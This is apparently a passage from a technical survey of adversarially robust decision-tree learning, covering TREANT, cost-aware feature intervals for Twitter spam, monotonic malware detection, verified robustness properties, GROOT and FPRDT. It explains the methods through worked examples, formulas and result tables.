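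Calzavara and colleagues demonstrate this on a regression problem with seven points, labeled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the squared error. An ordinary learner puts the first three points on the left of a split and the other four on the right. The leaf values are the averages, −1 and 2, and the loss is 2. The attacker can move only the point with label 0 across the threshold. Moving it to the right changes its prediction from −1 to 2 and raises the total loss to 5.

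Robust fitting gives leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6. The attacker still does best by moving the point to the right, where its loss is 2.56 rather than 2.25, but the total loss is now only 3.7. TREANT then passes the point to the right-hand branch, where the attacker would send it, and continues growing the tree.

### Attack invariance

The next split can undo this protection. Suppose the learner splits the right-hand branch on a second feature, which the attacker cannot change. One new leaf receives the point with label 0 and one of the points with label 2, and the other receives the remaining three. The best leaf values for these points are 1 and 2. If the attacker still moved the point with label 0 to the right, the total loss would fall to 2.5. But that point's loss is now 1 on the right and still 2.25 on the left, so the attacker leaves it on the left. The total loss is then 3.75, slightly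 worse than before the split.

TREANT prevents this by adding constraints that keep the attacker's earlier choice among the best ones. For every undecided point, it computes the point's loss in both leaves and calls the smaller of the two γ. If the attacker's best choice was to go right, then

- any subtree that later replaces the right leaf must give the point a loss of at least γ
- any subtree that later replaces the left leaf must give it a loss of at most γ.

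The learner passes these constraints down the tree. In the example, γ is 2.25, so the prediction for the point with label 0 must be at least 1.5 away from 0 on the right, and so the learner sets the new leaf to 1.5 instead of 1. The attacker gains nothing by changing the attack, and the loss under attack falls from 3.7 to 3.

Without the requirement of a high loss on a training point, the learner would improve predictions for an attack that nobody would carry out any more. The requirement makes training somewhat less flexible. Adjusting all three leaf values together would reduce the loss in the example to 2.75, but TREANT handles the two branches separately once it has split them.

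Calzavara and colleagues combine TREANT trees into random forests. If a forest averages its trees' outputs and the loss is convex, its loss under attack is at most the average of the trees' own losses under attack. Making each tree robust therefore helps make the forest robust, even though the trees are trained independently.

The 2019 preprint uses census, wine and credit data, and the journal version uses four data sets. As in the earlier census experiment, the tests try every relevant attack on each test input. The attacks had almost no effect on the forests but could severely degrade ensembles trained with adversarial boosting. These results do not show how the forests would fare against attackers with other rules.

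TREANT is slow because it runs a constrained numerical optimization for every candidate split, whereas an ordinary learner can compute the best leaf values with a formula, such as the average of the labels. Every point that the attacker can move also adds constraints to later splits. TREANT may also have to try many combinations of rules to find out which points can cross a threshold.

### Feature costs as intervals

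Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid the combinations by giving each feature its own interval. Their method, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2021, lets the attacker change feature j of an input from x_j to any value in

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]

where l_j limits decreases and h_j limits increases. An expert rates the cost of each direction as negligible, low, medium or high, considering what the change would cost in money, whether it would damage the attack, and whether it would attract attention. Each rating corresponds to an interval width, and cheaper changes get wider intervals.

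The researchers rated 25 features of links posted on Twitter, and the table gives some of the ratings. Spammers' links often pass through a chain of redirections before reaching the landing page, which has the harmful content.

| Feature | Cost of lowering it | Cost of raising it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains per server hosting landing pages | high | negligible | spreading the pages out means renting more servers that resist takedowns |
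| Distance the chain covers between countries | high | negligible | spammers have little control over where their machines are |
| Internet addresses per landing page | low | high | each additional address requires another such server |
| Hashtags | negligible | low | too many look suspicious |
| Tweets by the account | negligible | medium | simple filters catch extremely active accounts |

Suppose the attacker can lower the distance feature by up to 0.03 and raise it by up to 0.09. For a threshold of 0.50, the ambiguity set consists of the points between 0.41 and 0.53. With an ε of 0.09 in both directions, it would run from 0.41 to 0.59, and the learner would have to account for many moves the attacker can't make. The method can also set different intervals for different inputs, for example by not letting benign ones move at all. Vos and Verwer's later learner, GROOT, also accepts separate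 limits for each feature.

### Placing the ambiguous points one at a time

Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate the worst case for a split with the greedy search mentioned earlier instead of the four cases. The search starts with the points that cannot cross the threshold, then adds the ambiguous points one at a time, placing each on the side that makes the split worse. It works for any split score. In the earlier XGBoost example, where the lowest of the four cases was 0.57, it finds the true minimum of zero. It can miss the minimum in other examples because it never moves a point it has already placed. It also lacks TREANT's constraints, so later splits can still allow new attacks.

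The researchers first tested the search with the same ε for all features and compared it with ordinary training and the 2019 method of Chen and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the average L∞ distance that the exact solver found.

| Data and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, 2019 method | Accuracy, greedy search | Distance, ordinary | Distance, 2019 method | Distance, greedy search |
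|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, boosted | 97.8 | 96.4 | 99.3 | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna), boosted | 96.5 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Engine misfires (ijcnn1), boosted | 97.9 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, boosted | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 |
| Breast cancer, forest | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.387 |
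| RNA sequences, forest | 96.5 | 92.6 | 89.4 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Engine misfires, forest | 97.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.111 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, forest | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 0.041 | 0.190 | 0.266 |

The greedy search produced the largest distance in every row. On average, its distance was 1.25 times that of the 2019 method for boosted trees and 1.48 times for forests. The paper gives 1.7 for forests, which does not match its own four ratios. Part of the gain for boosted trees may come from a better choice of ε. On the RNA and misfire data, the 2019 method's models used an ε of 0.2 in training, while Chen, Wang and colleagues searched for the values that gave their own models the best accuracy and chose 0.035 and 0.02. The forests on these two data sets all used 0.03, so comparing them is fairer.

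The largest gain among the forests, on the misfire data, is misleading. About 90.5% of the test inputs are normal, so a model that never reports a misfire is 90.5% accurate. The accuracy and false-positive rate imply that the ordinary forest detected about 92% of the misfires, the forest trained with the 2019 method 43%, and the one trained with the greedy search 19%. The greedy-search forest is hard to evade largely because it nearly always predicts "normal". Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give it as a reason to use limits that fit the features.

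### Results on Twitter spam

For spam links, they trained 19 boosted models with different interval widths, using a data set of 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign tweets. They measured robustness by using the exact solver to minimize the attacker's total cost, a weighted sum of the changes to all features. Under the weighting called cost A here, each unit of change has weight 1 if it is rated negligible, 2 if low and 4 if medium, and changes rated high are impossible. Under cost B, the weights for negligible, low, medium and high ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The table compares three of the 19 models with ordinary boosting and with models from the 2019 method.

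| Training | Accuracy (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Average attack cost A | Average attack cost B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 2019 method, ε = 0.03 | 96.6 | 5.5 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| 2019 method, ε = 0.05 | 94.5 | 7.3 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| 2019 method, ε = 0.1 | 91.9 | 12.0 | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Intervals of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5 | 4.1 | 0.106 | 0.078 |
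| Intervals of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8 | 2.7 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Intervals of 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 | 94.5 | 5.9 | 0.109 | 0.090 |

The first interval model raised the attack cost from 0.010 to 0.106, but it falsely flagged about 2,900 of the roughly 71,000 benign test inputs, compared with about 630 for ordinary boosting. The model with intervals of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 offers a better balance. It was more accurate than the model with an ε of 0.03, raised half as many false alarms, and had a higher attack cost under both weightings.

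However, the models with an ε of 0.05 and 0.1 cost more to evade than any of the interval models. The 0.05 model was also as accurate as the last model in the table, though it had more false positives. Knowing the feature costs therefore helped most where accuracy had to stay high. The interval models also used the greedy search, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the costs rather than the search.

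Wider intervals did not reliably make models harder to evade. In the family that began with widths of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0, the average cost A rose from 0.099 to 0.106 with the next wider set and then fell to 0.034 with the widest, while accuracy dropped to 93.9%. The widths therefore have to be tuned. The attack costs measure changes to scaled features, with weights from the experts' ratings, and are not sums of money.

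### Monotonic trees for malware

A learner can make changes in one direction useless to the attacker, instead of limiting their size. A model is monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, never lowers the model's output. If the output measures suspicion and the model is increasing in all its features, an attacker cannot hide a detected malicious file by only raising feature values. This holds for every input, no matter how many features the attacker raises or by how much.

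Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained such a detector with an existing option in XGBoost. When a tree splits on a constrained feature, the right-hand leaf must have at least as high a value as the left-hand one. This rule alone is not enough, because later splits can break the ordering. For example, if the leaf values are 0.2 and 0.6, and a later split on the left creates a leaf with 0.9, a file in that leaf could lower its score to 0.6 by raising the feature. XGBoost therefore also bounds the values in each branch and passes these bounds down the tree, much as TREANT passes down its constraints. A sum of increasing trees is also increasing, so the guarantee holds for the whole ensemble.

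The guarantee is useful only if attackers can raise the features but not easily lower them. Incer and colleagues therefore examined how changes to a working file would affect each feature. They redesigned some features and dropped others.

| Information about the file | What the attacker can easily do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions it imports | add unused imports, or load the same function in a different way | one feature per library, whichever way the file loads it |
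| Digital signatures | remove one, or sign with a new key | only trusted signers count, and a missing signature has the value 1 |
| Packers, tools that hide a program's contents | start using a packer, or switch to another | one feature that shows whether the file uses any packer |
| Number of files it opens | open more files | features such as "opens at least 32 files" |
| Network addresses and header data | change them freely | dropped |

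Loading a function differently would have lowered one original feature and raised another, a change that monotonicity does not protect against. After the features were merged, this change no longer affects them. The researchers kept about 100,000 of the 200,000 features, including some or all of those in 8 of the original 13 categories.

They evaluated the detector using more than 1.1 million programs submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with a rate of 0.9%. The researchers call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost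 of security". It combines the effects of the constraint and of dropping half the features, which the experiment does not separate.

Flagging a file whenever either detector flags it removes most of this loss. With stricter cutoffs for both, the combined detector caught 75.2% of the malware on average over the five dates, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The monotonic part alone caught 56.0%, and attackers cannot hide those files by adding content. They may still be able to hide the other detected files, which only the ordinary detector catches.

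The guarantee does not cover removed features. An attacker who rewrites a program so that it no longer needs a suspicious library function can lower its score, although this takes work and may break the program. Microsoft likewise notes that adding clean features to malware does not defeat a monotonic model, but removing malicious features can. Monotonicity also does not help with malware that the detector never caught. The detector trained in March 2013 caught 44% of the malware in June 2014, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%, while one trained on data up to June 2014 caught 57%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

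### Properties verified for every input

Adversarial accuracy and certified bounds on robust test error describe only the inputs in a test set. Attackers change their behaviour over time, and the measured robustness may not hold for new inputs. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) extended guarantees for all inputs beyond monotonicity. Each of its properties concerns a pair of inputs, one before and one after a change. The table gives the settings for a detector of Twitter spam accounts.

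| Property | What it rules out | Setting for spam accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | lowering the score by moving a feature in its suspicious direction | more links or followed accounts, fewer followers, a younger account or a longer name |
| Stability | changing the score by more than a constant c through any change to one cheap feature | c = 8, for eight cheap features |
| High confidence | turning a confident malicious verdict into a benign one by changing one cheap feature | confidence of at least 98% |
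| Redundancy | turning such a verdict by changing features from only one group | four groups of two features |
| Small neighbourhood | changing the score by more than a set amount when every feature moves slightly | up to 0.1 standard deviations per feature, score change of at most 5 |

To decide which features are expensive to change, the researchers examined 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers. A spammer can still lower the score by paying for a short name or more followers.

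Some of these guarantees are weaker than they sound. The model classifies an account as malicious if its score is at least zero, and 98% confidence corresponds to a score of 3.9. Stability with c = 8 would let a change to one feature lower that score to −4.1. By itself, stability guarantees that an account stays flagged after such a change only if its original score is 8 or more, which is over 99.96% confidence. The high-confidence property is stricter, but it does not cover accounts that the model flags with less than 98% confidence.

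### Train, check and repair

The learner builds a model that satisfies the chosen properties in a loop:

1. XGBoost adds a tree. The learner rewrites each leaf as a rule, which adds the leaf's value to the score if the input passes all the tests on the path to it.
2. An integer program searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates a property. It has 0/1 variables for the tests and rules, with one copy for each input of the pair. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input.
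3. If the solver finds a violating pair, the learner adds a constraint on the rule values that would prevent the violation.
4. The learner retrains the rules for one pass through the data. It temporarily replaces the yes-or-no tests with smooth functions so that it can follow a gradient, and it adjusts the values to satisfy all the constraints collected so far.
5. It restores the yes-or-no tests and returns to step 2. Once the solver finds no more violations, XGBoost adds the next tree.

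In the paper's example, websites secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background threads, called web workers, so having more workers should never make a site look safer. The solver finds two sites that differ only in their number of workers, and the site with one worker gets a higher score than the site with three. The new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the values of the rules that apply to the one-worker and three-worker sites, respectively. Because the constraint covers every pair of sites that triggers the same two rules, adding it after one violation can correct the model for many inputs.

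This method turns every failure found during training into a constraint the model must satisfy, and the solver checks the result. Adversarial boosting also looks for failures during training, but it only adds them to the data, so the finished model may still get them wrong. Constrained training can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but all 15 models in the experiments satisfied their properties. Retraining can change the tests inside a rule, so the final rules need not form trees.

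The next table gives the percentage of malicious inputs detected and the false-positive rate, also in percent. The cryptojacking dataset has 4,000 websites, and the spam-account dataset has 40,000 accounts. The spam-link dataset is the one used in the cost-aware study.

| Model | Cryptojacking: detected | False positives | Spam accounts: detected | False positives | Spam links: detected | False positives |
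|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 100 | 0.3 | 87.0 | 2.3 | 99.0 | 1.5 |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 99.8 | 0.3 | 86.7 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 1.7 |
| Verified monotonicity | 100 | 0.3 | 83.2 | 3.2 | 96.3 | 3.5 |
| Verified stability | 100 | 0.3 | 86.0 | 2.1 | 92.9 | 3.3 |
| Verified high confidence | 100 | 0.3 | 86.1 | 2.6 | 97.6 | 5.4 |
| Verified small neighbourhood | 100 | 0.3 | 83.9 | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.8 |
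| All properties together | 100 | 3.2 | 81.6 | 2.4 | – | – |

For spam accounts, satisfying all five properties reduced detection by 5.4 percentage points and barely changed the false-positive rate. For cryptojacking, satisfying the four properties tested did not reduce detection but raised false positives about tenfold, from roughly 2 to 19 of about 600 benign test sites. For spam links, satisfying any one property raised the false-positive rate to nearly double or more.

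Someone who needs only monotonicity is better off with XGBoost's own option. It was more accurate than the verified version on both Twitter data sets and trained much faster. Ordinary XGBoost trained in about a minute. The median training time for verified models was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links.

A simpler alternative to enforcing the high-confidence property is to leave out the cheap features. On spam links, a tree ensemble without them detected 79.9% of the malicious inputs, compared with 97.6% for the verified model. Cheap features can therefore be useful when the learner limits how far an attacker can exploit them.

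### One action can change several features

The properties describe changes to feature values, but a single action by a spammer can change several features at once. Posting many harmless tweets without links raises an account's total and daily tweet counts and lowers the share of its tweets that contain links. The high-confidence property covers a change to only one of these features. The redundancy property doesn't cover the action either, because the tweet counts and the link shares belong to different groups. Neither guarantee therefore applies to this inexpensive tactic, although the model might still detect the account.

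The cost-aware method gives each feature its own interval, so it treats the number of countries in a redirection chain and the distance the chain covers as independent, although moving a server can change both. The intervals therefore allow some impossible combinations, and the learner may sacrifice accuracy to guard against them. Some real actions may also change a feature by more than its interval allows. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest budgets for each type of cost to rule out changes that would break the attack or make it conspicuous, but leave this for later work.

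Monotonic malware detection is less exposed to this problem. Adding code to a program may change hundreds of features at once, but if none of them decreases, the program's score cannot fall. The guarantee fails only if the action also lowers a feature, for example if a packer hides some of the program's imports from the scanner.

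## Faster training of robust trees, 2020 to 2022

TREANT and provable boosting can take hours to train on fewer than 15,000 points. Two later methods need about as many operations as ordinary tree learning. GROOT (Growing RObust Trees) replaces the search for the worst case with a formula. FPRDT (Fast Provably Robust Decision Tree) counts the training points on which an attacker could succeed and updates this count with little computation as the threshold moves.

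GROOT began as a master's thesis by Vos (2020), *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*. Vos and Verwer posted a paper on it in December 2020 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. The two versions use different test settings, so their results should be considered separately.

### A formula for the worst case

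GROOT scores a split by its adversarial Gini impurity, the highest weighted average impurity that an attacker can cause by moving nearby points across the threshold. Lower scores are better. Chen and colleagues had proposed this kind of score in 2019, but their search for the worst arrangement takes longer when more points lie near the threshold.

The simplest case is one in which only malicious points move. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of benign and malicious points that are certain to stay on the left, and R₀ and R₁ the same for the right. The attacker puts x of the I movable malicious points on the left and the rest on the right. With N points in total, the score is

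S(x) = (2/N) · [ L₀(L₁ + x)/(L₀ + L₁ + x) + R₀(R₁ + I − x)/(R₀ + R₁ + I − x) ]

The second derivative of this function is never positive, so the function is concave and has no separate local peaks in which a search could get stuck. Setting the first derivative to zero gives the attacker's best choice:

x* = (L₀(R₁ + I) − L₁R₀)/(L₀ + R₀)

At x*, malicious points make up the same share of both sides. If x* is not a whole number, the learner tries the whole numbers just below and above it. If x* is less than 0 or more than I, the worst case is the nearer of these two limits. The calculation takes the same time however many points can move.

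Suppose each side of a split has three benign points and one malicious point that are fixed, and four movable malicious points start on the right. Without an attack, the left side has an impurity of 0.375 and the right side 0.469, for a weighted average of 0.4375. The formula gives x* = (3·5 − 1·3)/6 = 2, so the attacker moves two points to the left. Each side then has three points of each class, and the score rises to 0.5. The node had the same impurity before the split, so the split no longer reduces it. If only one of the four points could move, the attacker could raise the score only to 0.486, and the split would still reduce impurity slightly.

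When both classes can move, the attacker chooses two numbers: m₀ benign and m₁ malicious points to put on the left. If I₀ and I₁ are the numbers of movable points in the two classes, the worst cases lie on a line:

m₀ = [ L₁(R₀ + I₀) − L₀(R₁ + I₁) + (L₀ + R₀ + I₀)·m₁ ] / (L₁ + R₁ + I₁)

At every point on this line, both sides of the split have the same mix of classes as the node, so the split provides no gain. GROOT picks the point on the line closest to the current arrangement, because this moves the fewest training points, and rounds its coordinates to whole numbers. If a coordinate falls outside the possible range, GROOT replaces it with the nearest limit.

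This last step can understate the attack. Suppose ten benign points are fixed on the left, two malicious points are fixed on the right, and eight more malicious points on the right can move. The closest point on the line is m₀ = −5 and m₁ = 5. Because no benign point can move, −5 is replaced with 0, and the resulting attack moves only five malicious points, for a score of 0.33. Moving all eight would raise the score to 0.44. GROOT would therefore choose this split over one with a true worst case of 0.40. The formula for one moving class does not have this problem.

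### Thresholds and movable points

An ordinary learner needs to try only one threshold between two neighbouring values. Under attack, the counts also change where the attacker becomes able, or stops being able, to move a point across the threshold. For a point at 0.4 and an ε of 0.1, GROOT therefore tries thresholds at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A node with n points has up to 3n thresholds per feature. Sorting them takes on the order of n log n operations, and scoring them takes less. For categorical features, GROOT tries every way to divide the categories into two groups, so each additional category doubles the work.

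After choosing a split, GROOT divides the movable points between the two children in the worst-case proportions. In the example with four movable points, two go to the left child and two to the right. GROOT leaves as many points as possible on their original side and randomly picks which ones to move. Vos explains that the points nearest the threshold may resemble each other in other features, so always moving those could bias later splits. Because of this random choice, two runs on the same data can produce different trees.

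Each point that an attacker could move across the split still goes to only one child, so later splits do not account for an attacker who sends it to the other child. Provable boosting counts such a point on both branches.

### Choosing the attacker

For each feature, the user gives GROOT one limit on how far an attacker can lower the value and another on how far the attacker can raise it. A limit of zero rules out changes in that direction, and an infinite limit allows changes of any size. The master's thesis also describes rules for categories, such as letting an attacker change "English (UK)" only to "English (US)" or "English (AU)". The user also decides whether attackers can change samples from both classes or only from the malicious one.

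GROOT has no overall budget like TREANT's. Vos argues that a budget requires arbitrary costs for changing different features, and that users can instead define a separate attacker for each level of strength. Without a budget, however, GROOT cannot represent an attacker who can change any two features but no more. It would instead train the tree against an attacker who can change every feature at once.

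The first version also has a parameter, ρ, for the share of attackers who try to evade the model. Many malware authors, for example, may never adapt their code to a particular detector. With ρ = 1, every movable malicious point can move, and with ρ = 0 none can. For values in between, the learner returns a random share of the movable points to their original side and treats them as fixed. In the example, ρ = 0.5 leaves two movable points, enough to make the split worthless. With ρ = 0.25, only one can move, and the score is 0.486. The parameter does not affect training time.

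The comparison in the first version uses only ρ = 1, so it doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy a lower value would recover. Vos's later description of the method omits ρ.

### Results of the first version

Vos and Verwer tested three robust learners on the same fourteen data sets used earlier for the ordinary trees of depth 4, again with an ε of 0.1, and let the attacker move samples from both classes. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent, averaged over five train-test splits. The "2019 method" column refers to the four-case approximation by Chen and colleagues, which Vos and Verwer applied to the Gini impurity.

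| Data | Ordinary | 2019 method | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email (spambase) | 34.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Breast cancer | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Parkinson's disease | 17.4 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Wine | 50.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Climate simulations | 74.8 | 84.4 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Sonar | 4.9 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Diabetes | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Survival after surgery (haberman) | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
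| Blood donors (blood-transfusion) | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Average of all fourteen | 55.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

GROOT did better than TREANT on nine data sets, worse on four and equally well on one. On many of them, the difference was smaller than the variation between the five splits of the data. Vos and Verwer suggest that TREANT's wins may come from its constraints, which prevent later splits in the tree from undoing earlier protection. On the sonar data, GROOT's 43.2% is worse than always predicting the same class.

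The master's thesis had reported a lead of 4.3 percentage points over TREANT against attackers who move both classes, but in the paper the lead was only 0.3 points. For the paper, Vos and Verwer changed TREANT's code so that an attacker could use each rule only once per feature, because repeated use would have allowed changes larger than ε. TREANT had done poorly in preliminary tests without this correction, which may explain the larger lead in the thesis.

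The first version does not state a scale for the features, and some results suggest that most of the data were in their original units. On the diabetes data, the ordinary tree's adversarial accuracy was 72.0% at an ε of 0.1. Andriushchenko and Hein scaled the features of the same data to between 0 and 1 and found a robust test error of 55.2% for ordinary boosted trees, or 44.8% accuracy, at an ε of only 0.05. In original units, a change of 0.1 is negligible for a feature such as age in years. Unscaled features would also explain why ordinary trees were as robust as GROOT's on the haberman and blood donor data.

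GROOT trained about 100 times faster than TREANT on average, finishing in seconds. It was not noticeably faster than the four-case approximation, but its trees were more robust by two percentage points on average. Both methods take constant time per threshold, and Vos and Verwer ran them in the same code. Ordinary trees still trained fastest, partly because they were trained with a highly optimized library.

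### Results of the conference version

For the 2021 version, Vos and Verwer scaled all features to between 0 and 1. They used a different ε for each data set, from 0.05 to 0.3, taking values from earlier work where possible. They also added random forests of GROOT trees. The averages exclude the spam data, on which TREANT did not finish.

Among single trees, GROOT's average adversarial accuracy was about one percentage point higher than TREANT's, at least seven points higher than the four-case method's and roughly 33 points higher than that of ordinary trees. GROOT trained between a thousand and a million times faster than TREANT. Among ensembles, GROOT forests averaged about 2.5 points higher than provable boosting, and Vos and Verwer report that the forests trained 100 to 1,000 times faster. The comparison used 100 trees per ensemble, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein had used held-out data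 to choose the number of trees for provable boosting. Tuning that number might therefore narrow the gap in robustness.

Under attack, forests performed almost no better than single trees. GROOT forests had an average rank of 1.5 among the ten models compared, and single GROOT trees had 1.8. Without an attack, ordinary random forests were about five percentage points more accurate than ordinary trees. On small tabular data sets like these, someone who needs robustness may therefore lose little by using a single tree of depth 4, which people can read.

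On images, provable boosting was more robust but much slower. Vos reports these results for two pairs of classes at an ε of 0.4:

| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | Ordinary forest | 99.7 | 0.0 | 3.9 seconds |
| | Forest, 2019 method | 98.9 | 89.1 | 2.1 minutes |
| | GROOT forest | 99.4 | 91.9 | 2.5 minutes |
| | Provable boosting | 99.2 | 92.7 | 5.1 hours |
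| Sandals and sneakers | Ordinary forest | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 seconds |
| | Forest, 2019 method | 90.0 | 52.6 | 4.3 minutes |
| | GROOT forest | 89.0 | 70.4 | 5.0 minutes |
| | Provable boosting | 88.9 | 75.9 | 13.5 hours |

Provable boosting took 122 and 162 times as long as GROOT, even though it used several processor cores. Its adversarial accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the digits and 5.5 points higher on the shoes. The larger gain could justify the extra hours of training for a model that is rarely retrained. GROOT's trees have no depth limit in these forests, so the models are large, which slows both prediction and robustness checks. Vos suggests shrinking the forests after training.

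### Counting the points an attacker can win

A low adversarial Gini impurity does not guarantee a low error under attack. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, attribute this to the score assigning each point to a single leaf, although a point's true loss under attack comes from the worst leaf it can reach anywhere in the tree. In ordinary training, minimizing the Gini impurity is equivalent to minimizing the squared error of the leaves' predictions. Guo and colleagues prove that minimizing the adversarial version minimizes a lower bound on the squared error under attack, so the true error can rise while the bound falls. Provable boosting is safer in this respect because it minimizes an upper bound.

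FPRDT directly minimizes the number of training points that the attacker can get misclassified, known as the adversarial 0-1 loss. A point counts as one error if any leaf within its reach predicts the wrong class, no matter how many such leaves there are. The tree grows as follows:

1. It starts as a single leaf that predicts the majority class. For each training point, the learner records how many reachable leaves predict the wrong class.
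2. Before splitting a leaf, the learner finds the points that can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere. These remain errors whatever the split does.
3. For each feature, it goes through the same three thresholds per point as GROOT. For each class, it keeps count of the other points that can reach only the left child, only the right child, or both.
4. These six counts give the total error for each of the four ways to label the two children. The learner keeps the best combination of feature, threshold and labels.
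5. It makes the split only if the total error falls. It then updates the record for each point and repeats the process in both children.

Moving to the next threshold changes only a few counts, so sorting the thresholds is again the slowest step. Each split takes on the order of n log n operations per feature. A smooth loss would require a separate numerical optimization at every threshold.

Step 2 is the main difference from GROOT. Suppose a leaf predicts "malicious" and holds four benign and six malicious points. A candidate split would put the benign points in a new leaf that predicts "benign", but two of the malicious points are close enough to reach it too. Adversarial Gini impurity falls from 0.48 to 0.27, so GROOT would make the split. But if three of the benign points can also reach another leaf that predicts "malicious", the attacker can still get those three misclassified. The split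 then protects only one benign point and exposes two malicious ones. If those two were safe before, the total error rises by one, and FPRDT rejects the split.

Every split FPRDT makes therefore lowers the tree's exact robust error on the training data. The learner is still greedy, so the tree may not be the best possible, and the guarantee does not extend to new inputs. Guo and colleagues tracked the training error under attack as trees grew. It fell steadily for FPRDT, but rose at times for GROOT and the 2019 method on some data sets, including one of clothing images and one of photographs.

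The rule in step 5 can also stop growth too early. Suppose a node has 80 benign and 20 malicious points, and a split would send 40 benign points to the left and the rest to the right. Both children would still predict "benign", so the number of errors would stay at 20 and FPRDT would not split the node. The Gini impurity would fall from 0.32 to 0.27, and a second split of the right child might then isolate the malicious points.

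### Boosting with the same trees

PRAdaBoost, short for Provably Robust AdaBoost, combines FPRDT trees into an ensemble. AdaBoost is an older boosting method in which each tree casts a weighted vote and each new tree concentrates on the points that earlier trees got wrong. PRAdaBoost instead concentrates on the points that an attacker can win:

1. All training points start with equal weights.
2. FPRDT grows a tree that minimizes the total weight of the points the attacker can win. Let e be their share of the total weight. If e exceeds one half, training stops.
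3. The tree gets a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
4. The learner multiplies the weight of each point the attacker can win by exp(α) and the weight of every other point by exp(−α), and returns to step 2.

If the attacker can cause the tree to misclassify points holding 20% of the weight, α is 0.69. Those points double in weight and the others halve, so both groups have the same total weight when training of the next tree starts. Like provable boosting, the method lets the attacker choose a different altered input for each tree.

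Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the training error under attack after T rounds:

robust training error ≤ exp(−2 Σ (½ − e_t)²)

where e_t is the value of e in round t. If the attacker wins 40% of the weight in every round, the limit is 13.5% after 100 trees and 0.25% after 300. However, such steady progress is impossible on some data. When two points of opposite classes lie so close that an attacker can turn both into the same input, no model can classify both correctly under attack. Their weights grow until new trees do little better than chance, and the limit stops falling.

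### Comparison on eighteen data sets

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on eighteen data sets with 351 to 15,170 points, running five-fold cross-validation five times. The next table gives average adversarial accuracy in percent for nine of the data sets. They report scaling features to between −1 and 1, whereas Vos and Verwer's conference version used 0 to 1, so comparisons within the table are safest.

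| Data | ε | GROOT tree | FPRDT | GROOT forest | Provable boosting | PRAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar readings (ionosphere) | 0.2 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Banknotes | 0.1 | 54.1 | 65.8 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Spam email | 0.05 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 75.4 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| Human activity (two classes) | 0.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
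| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.4 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 0.4 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| Sneakers and ankle boots | 0.2 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Photographs of aeroplanes and dogs | 0.1 | 48.5 | 68.8 | 52.6 | – | 69.1 |

Averaged over all eighteen data sets, FPRDT scored 78.0% and single GROOT trees scored 72.3%. Much of the difference comes from three pairs of classes in the CIFAR-10 photographs. On two of these pairs, GROOT trees scored below the 50% that always predicting the same class would achieve. Without the photographs, FPRDT's lead shrinks from 5.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The two methods were often nearly equal on the small tabular data sets.

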